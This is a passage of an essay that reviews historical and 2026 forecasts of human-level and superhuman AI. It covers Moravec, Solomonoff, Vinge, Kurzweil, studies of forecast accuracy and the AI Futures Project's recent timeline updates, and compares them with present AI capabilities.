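Moravec began writing about machine intelligence before *The Mighty Micro* came out. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI had disappointed people largely because researchers' computers were about a million times too slow. He was at Stanford, writing a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes for each picture, so a test could last hours. He could not try many of his ideas for improving it because they would have made it ten or a hundred times slower.

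In the 1978 version of the essay, he worked out the cost of a machine to match the brain as follows:

1. The brain has about 40 billion neurons, and each can switch on or off about a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion bits of computing a second.
2. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, managed about 8.5 million bits a second. The brain was therefore nearly five million times as powerful, which Moravec rounded to a million.
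3. A small computer almost as good as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would cost $1 billion.
4. Prices would fall a thousandfold in ten years, and $1 million would then buy "human equivalence".

He checked the ratio against human vision. He estimated that the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second on pictures of a million points each, while a PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to perform one. By this estimate, vision alone was 1.6 million times faster than the PDP-10, but he reduced the figure to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

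Moravec's boldest assumption was that the price would fall a thousandfold in ten years. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold every ten. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall in the first five years because microprocessors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars. At the usual rate, the machine would have taken fifteen years to reach $1 million, and using his full ratio of nearly five million would add about three years. By his own figures, the machine would therefore have arrived in the mid-1990s rather than the late 1980s.

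A reader who doubts one of the figures in Moravec's estimate can replace it and see how far the predicted date moves, but Evans's comparison between the chip and the steam engine has no figures to replace.

But the date is for the hardware, and a machine as powerful as the brain still needs a program. Moravec thought more computing power would help researchers find one, as strong engines had helped aircraft designers. With enough power, he wrote, even "a shingle will fly", and people can improve the shape afterwards. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

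Moravec repeatedly revised his date. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He then estimated that the brain performs a trillion operations a second. By the late 1990s he had raised this estimate to 100 trillion, and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

That is a slip of some 45 years, mainly because Moravec no longer expected anyone to pay for a giant project. The price trend explains very little of it. If computing costs fall a hundredfold every decade, a hundredfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds ten years, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than thirty.

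The cheap hardware has arrived roughly on time. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 can now do about 100 trillion operations a second of the simple kind that AI programs use. Computing power was not enough by itself, though. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that exceeded ten trillion operations a second, the figure Moravec gave in the mid-1980s for the whole brain, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

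### Solomonoff, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985), an American pioneer of machine learning, wrote that AI most needed a general theory of problem solving. He thought developing one might take one to fifty years, and more probably two to twenty-five. Machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text would follow five to ten years later. A few years after that, a machine would match human ability in fields such as mathematics and science.

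After another ten years there would be enough copies to equal the world's computer scientists, and about eleven years later the copies would far surpass them. If "a few years" means ten, the whole sequence ends between 2022 and 2076. The range is wide because Solomonoff did not claim to know when somebody would find the theory.

The last eleven years come from a small model of Good's intelligence explosion. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machine researchers, as a share of what it would cost at the start to match the human community. Solomonoff's two equations are:

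d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Cheaper computing makes the community grow faster, which in turn makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time.

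To estimate when the "infinity point" would come, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then and about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on gives an *R* of 0.1 and an infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036. He did not take infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely.

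The model has the same weakness as Good's argument. Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, however much they had already discovered. If each doubling of *x* instead took twice as much research as the one before, the equations would give exponential growth with no infinity point.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, based this largely on the trend in hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been predicting it was thirty years away for the previous three decades, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

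Vinge also explained how he might be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware might be ten billion times too weak, and progress would level off in the early 2000s. He agreed with Evans that competition would defeat any attempt to hold back, since a country that banned such machines would only let someone else get them first. But he was much less cheerful than Evans about the result, and thought human extinction was possible.

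Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted, reports this prediction and says he tied it to computers capable of a trillion operations a second. A supercomputer had already passed that speed by 1997, so Kurzweil must have meant cheaper computers, or the summary is missing a detail. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

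| Forecaster | Event | Date | Method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, 1979 | Ultra-intelligent machines | "Eventually" | Cheap chips, competition, advances in AI | Left the date open |
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence | Late 1980s | Computing power of the brain, price trend | Called the data scanty but gave no range |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines far beyond all computer scientists | 2022–2076 | Chain of milestones, growth model | Wide range for the missing theory |
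| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Mainly the hardware trend | A range, and reasons it might never happen |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Mainly the hardware trend | A single year |

The event each forecast predicts matters as much as its date. A machine could pass Kurzweil's test by equalling an ordinary person and still fall far short of the ultra-intelligent machines Evans forecast.

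### The record of such forecasts

Published AI timelines have a poor record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined 95 of them from 1950 to 2012. Over a third predicted human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years from the date of the forecast. Experts' dates were about as scattered as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of feedback. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years learns very little from the first ten, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day.

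Forecasts closer to the present can do better. Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged 42 per cent of them true or weakly true. This was a respectable result for predictions that were often quite specific. In two assessments that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

Good's forecasts fit the usual horizon very well. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces how his date moved. In 1959 Good guessed that the machine was about twenty years away, in 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years, which was still about two decades off.

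Evans published his book twenty-one years before 2000, which is within the same range. But he chose that year for his forecasts about cash, print and "dramatic" advances in AI, and the end of the century was an obvious choice for any popular book. His forecast of ultra-intelligent machines doesn't fit the pattern because he gave no time frame for it.

It fits better with another of Muehlhauser's findings, that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as something that might happen within a few decades, partly because the field's early optimism had failed so badly. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all made by extrapolating computing power. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the collection is incomplete, and it omits Solomonoff's paper. In 1977 McCarthy thought AI needed conceptual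 breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", which was probably a typical view. Evans was more outspoken than most people in the field, but he was just as careful about the date.

Sceptics have sometimes made the record look even worse than it is. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, an attack on Vinge and Kurzweil from about 2014, repeated a claim that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many reasons to distrust the magazine article that was the source of the claim. The Popular Science essay also quoted the writer Ramez Naam, who said that researchers were "just building better and better specialized systems". That was a fair description at the time, but one AI model can now write software, translate a contract and prove a theorem.

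### The forecasts of 2026

The best-known recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small American research group. In April 2025, its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates barely moved in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported feeling "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

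Less than three months later, the group changed its mind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, reports that all its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

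Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent.

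With a gap this large between the model and the measurement, either could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.2. Several of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They got a median of February 2027 by keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. In those unusual runs, AI speeds up research early, so they would be expected to finish early too.

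Still, the AI Futures Project has better evidence than Moravec or Vinge had. They extrapolated the price of components and hoped that intelligence would follow, while the project is trying to measure how much AI already contributes to AI research. It can also learn from its errors soon, because a forecast for 2027 can be checked within about a year.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on the machines' abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but AI may speed up the discovery of a drug without shortening the clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Evans's predicted twenty-hour week met the same kind of obstacle.

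Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Here they disagree most directly with the AI Futures Project, because a superhuman researcher would have to choose good questions as well as answer them. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which should show fairly soon who is right.

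The heads of the AI companies give short timelines. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). By comparison, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 no longer seems especially early. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December.

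Both men sell AI, so their optimism about dates is weak evidence. But Altman was not very confident that AI could take over its own improvement without something going wrong for people, and he wanted governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. If Evans was right about competition, such limits would work only if they bound every company and country.

### Present AI and Good's definition

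Armstrong and colleagues wrote that people can schedule progress by "grind" but not progress by insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote that timelines would be much less reliable if building AI was as hard as solving it. AI has since proved famous open conjectures, so it can now supply at least some of the insight.

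AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These achievements are astonishing by the standards of 1979, or even 2019, but they do not make a machine ultra-intelligent, because Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities and a single exception rules a machine out. Open-ended research is an exception for now, if Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers are right. A proof is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because a computer can check every step.

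However, Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing better machines, but they could be mediocre at other tasks, such as writing novels. Michie's "tear away process", in which ordinary expert programs help to build their successors, is closer to what is happening. If METR's estimate is roughly right, that process has begun, about forty years later than the early 1980s, when Michie expected scientists to notice it.

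The dramatic advances that Evans expected by 2000 have also come about. For most people they began with ChatGPT in late 2022, about twenty-two years after his date and twelve years after the extra decade he allowed had ended. His forecast that machines would take over some of the judgement of professionals is also coming true. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Microsoft said in October 2026 that its diagnostic system was better than doctors at difficult cases. Doctors have still kept most of their authority, because a better diagnosis does not by itself change who may prescribe drugs or who is responsible for mistakes.

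Evans was right that businesses would pay for more intelligent machines, although customers took much longer than he expected to want general ones. He was wrong to think that nobody would need to set out to build an ultra-intelligent machine. OpenAI is explicitly aiming for what Altman, quoted by Kokotajlo and colleagues, calls "superintelligence in the true sense of the word."
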